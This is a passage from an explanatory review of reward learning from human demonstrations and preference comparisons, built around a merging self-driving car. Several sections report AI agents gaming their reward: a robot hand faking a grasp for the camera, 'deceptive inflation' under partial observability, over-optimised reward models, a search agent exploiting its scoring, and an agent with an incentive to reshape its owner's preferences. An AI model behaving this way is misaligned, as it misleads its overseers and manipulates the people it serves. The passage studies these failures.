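Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of two sessions with the same person and found that the two models agreed on about 80% of possible cases. For a simulated person who followed one fixed rule, the same procedure gave 89%, so roughly half of the disagreement comes from fitting models to only 60 answers. The rest suggests that people's priorities changed between sessions. A designer could guard against a misleading model by mixing some random questions in with the deliberately chosen ones and checking whether the model predicts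 the answers.

### Choices that people would rather not make

Some instability arises because the survey demands a choice from someone who doesn't have a preference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues' "about equal" button is the obvious remedy. Their choice model for it adds a threshold δ, which sets how large a difference has to be before she is likely to act on it:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\delta - \beta \times (\text{reward of first} - \text{reward of second}))}$$

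$$P(\text{about equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1) \times P(\text{first}) \times P(\text{second})$$

P(second) has the same form as P(first), with the two rewards swapped. With δ = 1 and β = 5, an even-handed owner who is shown A and C again presses the button 46% of the time, while a hurried or cautious one presses it 17% of the time. One press therefore raises the probability of the even-handed candidate from 33% to 58%. Without the button, either answer would leave it at 33%.

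This works only if she presses the button because the two merges are about equally good to her. She might also press it because she can't see any difference, or because she thinks the difference shouldn't count. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) describes a test of the method that refines demonstrations with comparisons. Users in the test complained that some questions offered two options that looked the same or seemed irrelevant to the task. Separate buttons for "I can't tell" and "this shouldn't matter" would keep the software from mistaking these reactions for indifference. The second button would also have let people in the Moral Machine reject a dimension.

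In some domains, an honest answer of "about equal" doesn't settle what the agent should do. Boerstler and colleagues observe that a judge may be indifferent between two kidney patients, but the patients care which of them is chosen. The agent needs a fair way to break the tie, which the judge's preferences can't supply.

### Rewarding what looks good on screen

People judge what the screen shows them, which may not be what happened. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers added lines to the picture to help people judge depth. In Biyik and colleagues' driving study, one participant similarly mistook collisions for near misses.

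Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people see only part of a scene but the software treats their judgments as based on all of it. Suppose the even-handed owner judges merges from a clip of the view through the windscreen. Cutting in leaves a gap of 0.4 to the car in front but only 0.1 to the car behind, which the clip doesn't show. She takes the gap to be 0.4, so she values cutting in at 0.65 when it is really worth 0.50. She correctly values waiting for a space at 0.55, so a car that learns to earn her approval will cut in, even though waiting is worth more.

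Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The car looks better to her because it makes her overestimate it more. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive her, because training favours whatever gets approval.

The opposite error leads to overjustification. Suppose the car can't cut in, and its owner can't see how much room there is behind when it waits for a space. She assumes a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.6, so waiting looks worth 0.40 when it is really worth 0.55. The car could instead hold back until the traffic behind appears in the mirror. This reduces the time saved from 0.5 to 0.4, but she can now see the gap, so she correctly values the choice at 0.50. The car gives up 0.05 of real value to show her that it is driving well.

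Their main result is that when training of this kind produces a policy that falls short of the best one, the policy must show at least one of these two faults. The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

$$\text{reward she believes in} = \text{real reward} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}$$

A policy that looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse must cause more overestimation than the best policy does, less underestimation, or both.

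The software can infer the person's preferences more accurately if it accounts for what she saw. This is sometimes enough to recover what she wants, but sometimes her answers still fit several reward functions, and more answers wouldn't help. For example, if no clip ever shows or hints at the driver behind, her answers can't reveal how much she minds making him brake. A simulator can fix this because it tracks every vehicle's position and can replay the merge from above. But the designer has to realise that the driver behind matters, which brings back the problem of the script.

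### What a preference between two clips means

The software can misinterpret the owner's answer if its model of how people choose is wrong, even when the script is complete, the owner is consistent and the screen shows everything. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to judge clips by how good the agent's decisions were.

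In one example, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another clip, a crash seems likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip. The usual model predicts that they would prefer the first, because nothing bad happens within it, while the second includes a scrape.

The alternative model uses regret, which measures how much worse the car did than it could have done. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

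$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left( \text{reward during the clip} + V(\text{end}) \right)$$

where V is the most reward that the car could still collect from a given situation. For illustration, let a crash cost 100 and a scrape cost 1, and suppose that a scrape is the best possible outcome from the start of the second clip.

| Clip | V at the start | Reward during the clip | V at the end | Regret |
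|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, the owner has a 73% chance of preferring the first clip under the summed-reward model, but is almost certain to prefer the second under the regret model. If she picks the second and the software uses the summed-reward model, it will treat her answer as evidence that scraping a wall is better than driving without touching anything, and enough such answers could teach a car to scrape walls.

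The models also differ when luck is involved. If a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning, the summed-reward model scores it highly because of the prize. The full regret model treats buying the ticket as a bad decision whatever the outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either of these ways, depending on how the question is asked.

They tested both models on real people's preferences in a simple grid world. The regret model predicted the preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that fitted people's preferences better. They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret would identify a reward function with the right best policies. Answers based on summed reward don't always guarantee this, for example when people never make mistakes. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. A passenger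 who doesn't realise that the car is going too fast to stop may see nothing wrong with the first clip.

The merging queries avoid part of this problem because both clips start from the same scene, so V at the start is the same for both. The endings still differ, though. A clip of the car cutting in ends with open road ahead, and an owner who picks it may be thinking of the rest of the journey. Where actions have predictable results, the two models agree if both clips start in the same situation and run until the task is finished, so a designer can reduce the difference between the models by showing longer clips.

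A more controversial approach is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2025) tests three ways of getting people to answer as a chosen model assumes: showing them the quantities the model uses, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects. The researchers stress that they were trying to change how people express their preferences, not what they want.

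The first method is hard to use outside an experiment, because calculating a clip's summed reward or regret requires the reward function that the software is trying to learn. Training an owner to follow the summed-reward model would mean teaching her to ignore where a clip ends and choose the car that is about to hit the wall. Her answers would then suit the algorithm, but she might no longer notice when the algorithm's questions were the wrong ones. It is also hard to change only how she expresses a preference if she is still forming it while she answers, as some of the kidney participants may have been. Rewording the question seems the least intrusive of the three methods. An owner can sincerely answer either "Which car made better decisions?" or "Which clip had the better outcome?", as long as the software uses the model that matches the question.

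## What can still go wrong once the agent acts on what it has learned?

The merging car estimates its owner's reward function, either from her driving or from her answers, and then looks for driving that scores well on that estimate. An estimate that fits all the evidence can still leave out something she cares about, give weight to the wrong thing, or be wrong in situations the evidence didn't cover. It can also become out of date.

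### Features that the model lacks

Suppose the owner is in a hurry (w = 0.2), but sharp movements make her carsick. Let sway measure those movements from 0 to 1, and let her true reward be the usual weighted sum minus the sway. Cutting in has a sway of 0.8, waiting for a space 0.4 and staying behind the lorry 0. She chooses the manoeuvres while riding as a passenger, and the car tries to fit a reward to her choices using only gap and time.

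| Manoeuvre | True reward | How often she chooses it | Prediction if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cut in | −0.06 | 12% | 6% |
| B, wait for a space | 0.12 | 29% | 29% |
| C, stay behind | 0.26 | 59% | 65% |

The cautious candidate (w = 0.8) predicts her choices well, although she is the hurried one. Its probability is 88% after ten typical merges (one A, three B and six C) and more than 99.99% after 50 in the same proportions.

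The mistake matters when a larger gap no longer comes with less sway. Suppose the car can either swerve into a large space (gap 0.9, time saved 0.5, sway 1) or drift gently into a small one (gap 0.1, time saved 0.9, sway 0). The car estimates that the swerve is worth 0.82 and the gentle move 0.26, so it swerves. The swerve is actually worth −0.42 to her, and the gentle move 0.74.

Keeping a probability for every candidate doesn't prevent overconfidence here. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such methods estimate which candidate is right without checking whether any of them is. The paper proposes that the robot assess how well its candidates explain what the person does, and use that to decide how much to learn from her. It demonstrates this on a seven-jointed robot arm. With the carsick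 owner, the cautious candidate fits her choices so well that this check wouldn't reveal a problem until the software offered her the swerve and the gentle move. The cautious candidate gives a 94% chance that she picks the swerve, and she almost never would.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how a missing feature affected a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. When the reward model had all the relevant information, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers hid the information about the food, it succeeded 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward function succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The robot could therefore feed someone without that information, but the reward model needed it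 to learn what counted as success.

Both methods can miss the owner's carsickness. If she feels sick only as a passenger, neither her own driving nor her responses to clips on a stationary screen will reveal it. Scenario elicitation has a small advantage because the designer can ask her what bothers her in a car and then set up the choice between the swerve and the gentle move, while an observer has to wait for that choice to arise.

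### Credit for the wrong thing

A model can have all the right features and still give weight to one that merely accompanies good behaviour, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from a person's demonstrations. The network's camera shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's behaviour very well. When the network drives, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing prompts the network to start braking.

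The paper's experiments used two simulated control problems and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the network could also see the demonstrator's previous action, which tends to resemble the next one. Those networks predicted unseen actions by the demonstrator almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform the task well, or never did. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that didn't, yet it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied widely, but the network that saw past positions also needed more than twice as many interventions.

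These networks used behaviour cloning, so the results don't apply directly to IRL. IRL has some protection because it checks what its reward function would make the car do. A reward for having the brake light on would make the car brake constantly, which the owner doesn't do. De Haan and colleagues tested a method that also compares its own attempts with the demonstrations. It overcame the problem in simulated hopping after about 1,500 attempts, but did no better than chance on the Atari games.

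Checking the predictions doesn't help when two things always occur together. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then fail when someone moves the bowl.

Learning from comparisons can cause the same confusion. Tien and colleagues compared every pair of 324 simulated trajectories for each of three robot tasks, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task. They labelled the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred. The learned reward functions predicted new comparisons very accurately, but the robots that followed them did badly.

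| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

(The feeding figures come from separate training runs from those in the experiment with the hidden food.)

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning was an extreme form of it that the data didn't contain. In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon toward the back of the person's head was usually an improvement. The learned reward function kept rewarding this even when the spoon went behind the head. Increasing the training data from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the reaching robot's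 success rate only from 4% to 10%.

Removing irrelevant features, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature, the position of the spoon, was relevant. Someone also has to know which features are irrelevant. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, get some of this information by letting people add a reason to each comparison. If someone says that a robot moved more slowly and kept away from people, a language model links the remark to speed and distance, and the software adjusts the reward for the relevant parts of the trajectory. They report improvements in simulation, and they also collected real people's comparisons of a robot moving through a simulated corridor. The language model chooses from a list of features that the designer wrote, so it can't add a missing one.

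For demonstrations, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the person was looking, which could show that a driver braked for a pedestrian rather than for a light. De Haan and colleagues instead train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then experiment to find which subset works. In the control problems, tens of attempts were enough to find it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that De Haan and colleagues used simplified tasks and added the misleading input themselves, and that their method needs access to the environment. The method also needs either an expert to consult or a score for each attempt, and a car that is still learning what its owner wants has no such score.

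No experiment here compares the two methods directly. Causal confusion is probably a greater danger with demonstrations, because the person's habits determine which features occur together. In a simulator, a designer can vary those features separately, but only if they suspect a connection. Tien and colleagues found that misleading patterns can remain in tens of thousands of comparisons.

### Searching out the model's mistakes

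Small errors in a reward function matter more when an agent searches through many options, because the options that score highest tend to be ones whose reward is overestimated. Suppose that all the car's options are equally good, and the errors in its reward estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest-scoring of three options will look about 0.08 better than it is, and the highest-scoring of a thousand about 0.32 better. If the agent keeps searching for higher scores and the true reward falls as its score rises, this is called over-optimisation.

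Some errors, such as overrating everything by the same amount, are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that errors matter when they favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for the person. Its scores counted as the truth, and smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. In the simplest search, a language model wrote n answers and the software kept the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. The true score then followed this curve:

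$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here a and b depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new behaviour departs from the original. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using searches over up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches over up to 60,000. Training the reward models on more comparisons raised the true score and reduced the decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 they learned almost nothing.

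A common remedy is to limit how far the agent may depart from known behaviour. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit should depend on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

K should therefore grow in line with log M. A tighter limit wastes some of the comparisons, while a looser one risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large language model again took the place of people. The proof assumes that each response has a separate value, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. This assumption is too pessimistic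 for the merging car, where every answer gives information about w and therefore about every merge.

Over-optimisation also affects agents that use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a language model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward gave separate points for searching, citing sources, using the right format and being correct. Between the 500th and 1,000th training steps, the model's score rose while its share of exactly correct answers fell from about 27% to 20%. This reward was written by hand, but the model exploited it in the same way that agents exploit rewards learned from people.

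In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned reward model called Robometer to score its attempts from camera images. The robot's success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the researchers instead trained it on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task, success rose to 31% and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

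Two common checks had missed the problem. The robot's success rate was rising, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

A formula for the best policy under a penalty on departure explains the result:

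$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{trajectory}) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\text{trajectory}) \times \exp(k \times \text{score})$$

A larger k means a weaker penalty. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Because both outcomes scored far above the overall average, training made both more common. As a rough illustration, if every attempt is given the average score for its outcome and k is set to 2, the predicted rates are 30% for successes and 23% for wrong-drawer failures, close to the 27% and 25% that training produced.

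Luo and colleagues turned this into a test to run before training. It compares the average score for an unwanted outcome with the average score for the behaviour that outcome could replace. The test was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In one task where a robot had to stack a cube, they predicted which of three layouts would cause trouble. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout and eliminated them in the other two. The test is a good model for trying out a reward function on fresh scenarios because its examples come from the agent's own behaviour, but someone has to think of the unwanted outcome first.

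To repair this, they scored each attempt again after digitally putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. The robot then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures almost disappeared. This works in a simulator, where software can move the objects back. Robometer also measures whether a robot has done a task, rather than what a particular owner likes, so the experiments don't show how often a personal reward function would fail this way.

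Limiting how far a policy moves from its starting point slows over-optimisation but doesn't correct the reward function. In the language-model experiments, penalising this movement worked like stopping training early. In the robot experiment, wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved further away. Tien and colleagues used a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and penalised it, but their robot exploited that network too and did even worse.

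Asking the person again is more promising in principle, because they can reject behaviour the model overrates. ReQueST does this by asking about invented trajectories before the agent acts. But when Tien and colleagues added comparisons of their robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, the reward function still predicted comparisons well, but the confusion remained. New answers correct a mistake only if the model can represent the correction and generalises correctly from it.

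IRL is less prone to over-optimisation because many of its algorithms repeatedly compare the planned behaviour with the driver's and correct the reward weights. A reward function learned from her choices between simulated scenarios gets this correction only if someone shows her the car's new behaviour. IRL's advantage applies only to the features the car measures and the roads where she drove.

### From the simulator to the road

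An agent may also behave differently once it leaves the simulator. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent that seems to be collecting the coin may have learned to run right, and nobody can tell until the coin is placed somewhere else.

Luo and colleagues ran their drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training. The policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, about as often as in simulation, while their success rate fell from 27% in simulation to 18% on the real arm. The comparison is rough because the real trials used only three of the five trained policies.

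Training reward models on real data should help. Lee and Wagenmaker (2026), in *RoboReward*, found that none of the vision-language models they tested judged robot behaviour well across all tasks. They also trained their own model on recordings of real robots. A physical robot learned better with rewards from this model than with rewards from Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it learned best with rewards from people.

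The agent can also ask questions after it has left the simulator. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) train an agent on many possible reward functions, then have it keep a posterior over them while it works. Before acting, the agent estimates how much an answer would improve the value of its next action, and asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. In the merging example, asking the owner to choose between A and C before any other evidence would raise the expected reward of the car's best choice by 0.083. After she has cut in once, the same question would add only 0.011, because she would pick A about 75% of the time, and the car already plans to cut in. If she picked C, waiting for a space would be only slightly better than cutting in. With a threshold of 0.05, the car would ask only in the first case.

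In simulated highway driving, this method scored higher and asked fewer questions than agents that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain. People in a user study also preferred its questions and driving, and it worked on a real robot arm that pushed a cup to a chosen place. The method can't discover a preference that none of the possible reward functions includes, such as the owner's dislike of sway. A passenger may also struggle to answer during a merge, so a car would often have to ask before or after the journey.

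Scenario elicitation usually collects its evidence on a screen, so it is more exposed to differences between simulation and reality. IRL avoids this problem if the owner demonstrates on a real road, but active IRL doesn't, because it needs a simulator for dangerous situations. With either method, the owner could take a few cautious rides in the real car to check whether she still likes what she chose on the screen.

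### Preferences that change

Even a correct reward function can become out of date, and the agent may be the cause. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the person's reward function depend on a state of mind θ, which the agent's actions can alter. A designer must then decide which state of mind should judge each step. Two obvious choices are

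$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(\text{step } t) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } t)$$

The first evaluates each step by what the person wants at the time, and the second by what they wanted at the start.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. With the real-time measure, converting him scores best over any plan longer than two steps. The initial measure avoids this, but if Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would show him conspiracy theories forever. The paper calls this reward lock-in.

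The merging car could have a similar incentive. An even-handed owner gets at most 0.55 from a merge, while a hurried one gets 0.74 from cutting in. Suppose that ten cut-ins would get her used to small gaps and turn her into a hurried owner. Each would be worth 0.05 less to her than waiting for a space, so the car would lose 0.5 in total, then gain 0.19 on every later merge. By the third one, changing her would have paid off. (This assumes that a point of reward means the same to her before and after the change.)

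Planning over a shorter period reduces this incentive because the car has less time to recover the early loss. Carroll and colleagues consider this a partial remedy, since short-term planning can encourage other kinds of influence. They compared eight definitions of what it means for an agent to serve someone whose preferences change. Each definition either allowed influence that the person might not want or was so cautious that it would often have the agent do nothing.

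Asking the owner again would show that her preferences had changed, but not whether the change was good. If the car also planned to maximise her future ratings, asking again would reward it for changing her preferences. A designer could instead have the car base each plan on her preferences at the time of planning, and update its behaviour when she gives new answers. This would remove the car's incentive to change her preferences deliberately, though they might still change as she got used to its driving.

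When the agent collects evidence matters more here than which of the two methods it uses. A self-driving car that learns its owner's preferences from a single session of scenarios may keep following them after they have changed. Continuous observation avoids this, but the car's own influence may increasingly shape what it observes. Once the car does most of the driving, the owner gives fewer demonstrations, and much of what the car can still observe is her reactions to it.

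## Which method learns more from the same effort, and does combining them help?

A designer with an hour of the owner's time could spend it on demonstrations, questions, or both. Few studies compare these options directly, and they measure effort in different ways, such as the number of questions or the computer's running time. In the main comparisons with human participants, the researchers who proposed the new method also chose the version of IRL it was compared with.

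### Teaching a robot arm

Palan and colleagues combined the two methods in a system called DemPref. It uses Bayesian IRL to turn one or more demonstrations into a posterior over reward functions, then narrows the posterior with comparison queries. The idea is that a demonstration quickly shows roughly what a person wants, while comparisons are slow to get that far but precise once few candidate reward functions remain.

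In simulation, one demonstration and ten queries brought the software as close to the true weights as 30 queries alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a task where a robot arm reached for a goal. Three demonstrations worked better than one for landing and, early on, for driving, but worse than one for the arm. Palan and colleagues attribute the arm result to the arm being harder to control, which made its demonstrations poorer. Adding more of them made the software more confident in the wrong weights.

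One variant of DemPref makes better use of a poor demonstration by showing it alongside two new trajectories and asking the person to rank all three. If one of the new ones ranks first, it replaces the demonstration in the next query. In the driving task, after a poor demonstration, it took far more than 25 ordinary queries to achieve as much as ten of these. The gain was smaller when the demonstration was good.

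Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real seven-joint robot arm, using the basic version of DemPref. Each person trained it twice, once with Bayesian IRL by giving five demonstrations, and once with DemPref by giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparison queries. They steered the arm with a keyboard, and the training took about 30 minutes of human time. After watching the results, they judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

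The researchers chose five demonstrations and 15 queries because, with those numbers, a simulated person did about equally well with either system. The difference in the real study therefore probably comes from something the simulation left out, and several participants said they struggled to control the arm. Many of the IRL robots never tried to reach the goal. They had learned to avoid an obstacle too strongly, and in one of the two test layouts the obstacle was closer than it had been in training. More varied training layouts might have prevented this.

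Nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show that real people need the demonstration. It also doesn't show that DemPref takes less effort. Participants didn't rate it as significantly easier to use, and they had to wait about 45 seconds for each query, or about 11 minutes over 15 queries. The researchers also told everyone that the arm should reach the goal, avoid the obstacle and stay low. The study therefore tests how well people can convey an assigned goal, which may be easier than conveying a preference of their own.

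### Why demonstrations usually come first

DemPref starts with demonstrations, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, offer a proof that this is the right order. For one demonstration D and one answer q, the total information about the weights w is

$$I(w; D, q) = I(w; D) + I(w; q \mid D)$$

The first term is the same whether the software counts the demonstration before or after the answer. The second term is largest when the software has already seen the demonstration, because it can then choose the question that best resolves what the demonstration left uncertain.

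The proof holds for a single question. For a series, the software picks each question without planning ahead, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge doesn't guarantee the most informative series. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. The proof also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration at any point. A recording of last week's commute meets that assumption, but active IRL doesn't, because the software could use her answers to decide where she should start driving.

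The proof doesn't establish how many demonstrations to collect before switching to questions. Bıyık and colleagues leave that open, having seen that extra demonstrations can do harm. They also mention a drawback identified in later research by Habibian and colleagues, which is that easy, informative questions can make a person think the robot hasn't understood things it has already learned. For example, if an owner has cut in all week and her car asks whether she would like to stay behind a lorry, she may think it has learned nothing from her driving.

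How much a demonstration counts depends on β. Bıyık and colleagues chose a default β of 0.02 for demonstrations, rather than measuring it, while their standard model of comparisons amounts to a β of 1. They therefore assume that a given difference in reward influences a demonstration one-fiftieth as much as it influences an answer to a comparison.

### When a comparison is worth more

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that designers should measure β, the person's reliability, for each kind of evidence, and that starting with demonstrations is not always best. They simulated people in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colour of each square. Even when a simulated person was equally reliable at demonstrating and comparing, comparisons revealed more at low values of β and demonstrations revealed more at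 high ones.

The same is true of the merging example. At the wheel, the owner can cut in (A), wait for a space (B) or stay behind (C). The table compares one such choice with one answer to a query that shows only A and C. The three candidates start out equally likely.

| β | Information from a choice at the wheel (bits) | Information from comparing A and C (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
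| 5 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

When the owner chooses unreliably, a choice of B reveals little, because all three kinds of owner pick it fairly often. When she chooses reliably, B is useful because it identifies the even-handed owner, who would otherwise have to choose between A and C at random. A real merge involves many small decisions, so it would reveal more than this single choice.

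People may also be more reliable at one task than the other. If the owner drives with a β of 5 but judges clips with a β of 10, her comparison of clips yields 0.62 bits and her choice at the wheel yields 0.30. The proof about order still holds, so if the car will have both kinds of evidence, it should use the demonstration before choosing its questions. But if it can ask for only one more thing and she is a poor demonstrator, it may do better to ask a question.

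A designer who is unsure about β should guess low. Suppose a cautious owner cuts in once by mistake. With β = 5, the software still gives the cautious candidate a probability of about 1 in 18, but with β = 20 this falls to about 1 in 18,000, and it would take a lot of later evidence to correct this. Ghosal and colleagues also found in their simulations that underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it.

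To measure β, they gave people a known goal and recorded how well they pursued it. Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Using the measured β improved what the software learned from demonstrations, especially when the software also chose which kind of evidence to request. It made little difference to comparisons because people answered those almost perfectly. The researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary driving, which most adults can demonstrate well.

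Even a well-measured β can't correct every bias. In simulation, it helped when people were too short-sighted, but not when they overestimated the chance of a good outcome. Ghosal and colleagues also count a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, without accounting for the time or mental effort each takes. A car could record a week of merges while its owner drives to work, but even a short questionnaire takes extra time.

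### Telling a drone where to search

*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) reports a more recent comparison. Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, planned a drone's search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness. Using the researchers' interface, RINAO, they marked points to visit or avoid, sketched areas on the map, and gave instructions such as "Go north of the neighbourhood". They could also say which features, such as trails or streams, mattered most. The software inferred a weight for each feature and displayed the value of searching each part of the map.

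RINAO is partly a form of scenario elicitation. The researchers wrote the scenario, and the experts stated what they wanted instead of flying the drone. The software treats each marked point as a choice, using the formula

$$P(\text{visit}) = \frac{e^{r}}{1 + e^{r}}$$

where r is the value of the location. This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between that location and an alternative worth zero. The main difference from scenario elicitation is that no one asked the experts to answer particular probes. They decided what to tell the software, so it couldn't target whatever it was most unsure about. On the other hand, they could raise considerations that nobody had asked about. When they listed what mattered to them, the most common features that the software lacked were peaks and ridges.

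For the comparison, Ray and colleagues used Abbeel and Ng's 2004 IRL algorithm, which learned from flight paths the experts drew on the map. They scored both methods on five measures.

| Measure | RINAO | IRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the features that the expert listed freely | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Match with the expert's ranking of given features | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Agreement on 12 pairs of flight paths | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
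| Value given to the expert's ideal path, relative to the software's | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Error in rating 21 locations (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

RINAO had the better average on all five, but only two of the differences are statistically significant, and one of those is tiny. The other is the error in rating locations, which Ray and colleagues calculated as

$$\text{error} = \sum_{\text{locations}} \frac{(\text{software's rating} - \text{expert's rating})^2}{\text{variance of the software's estimate}}$$

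The error is divided by the variance, so an algorithm that reports more uncertainty gets a lower error for the same mistake. RINAO's greater uncertainty may therefore explain part of its advantage here. On the pairs of flight paths, which most resemble ordinary comparison queries, both methods agreed with the experts only about half the time.

RINAO took an average of 1.74 seconds to calculate its answer, compared with 13.97 for IRL, and used 1.6% as much data. These figures measure the computer's time and the number of points on the map, so they don't show that RINAO took less of the experts' time. One expert revised the inputs 17 times. The experts could also see RINAO's map and correct it until they were satisfied, whereas they drew their flight paths for IRL without such feedback. The study suggests that an old form of IRL is poorly suited to this job, since even experts found it hard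 to draw the path they wanted. One said, "It's hard to choose a single flight path that I would follow."

Driving researchers often score a planner by how closely it follows a recorded drive, which treats whatever the driver did as correct. Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, includes people's ratings of possible trajectories in difficult scenes, so researchers can compare the two standards. If the recorded driver cut in, a planner that waited for a space would score badly on closeness, although the raters might prefer it. But the raters judge driving in general, so a planner they all liked might not suit a particular owner.

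### Does learning from behaviour earn trust?

An agent can also learn while it works with someone. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 24 students searched 40 sites in a simulated town, some of which held threats. At each site, a robotic adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, while meeting a threat without it reduced health. The students made the final decision, and the adviser used Bayesian IRL to infer how each student weighed health against time.

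Someone who follows advice may do so because she agrees with it or because she trusts the adviser. The algorithm allows for this with the formula

$$P(\text{follows the advice}) = t + (1 - t) \times p$$

where t is her trust and p is the probability that she would have chosen the same action on her own. Suppose t is 0.8, and the adviser is considering two kinds of person, for whom p is 0.9 and 0.1. They would follow the advice 98% and 82% of the time, so following it reveals little about which kind she is. They would reject it 2% and 18% of the time, so a single rejection makes the second kind nine times as likely relative to the first. The same problem affects any agent that learns from people who tend to accept its suggestions, such as the drivers who follow a navigation app.

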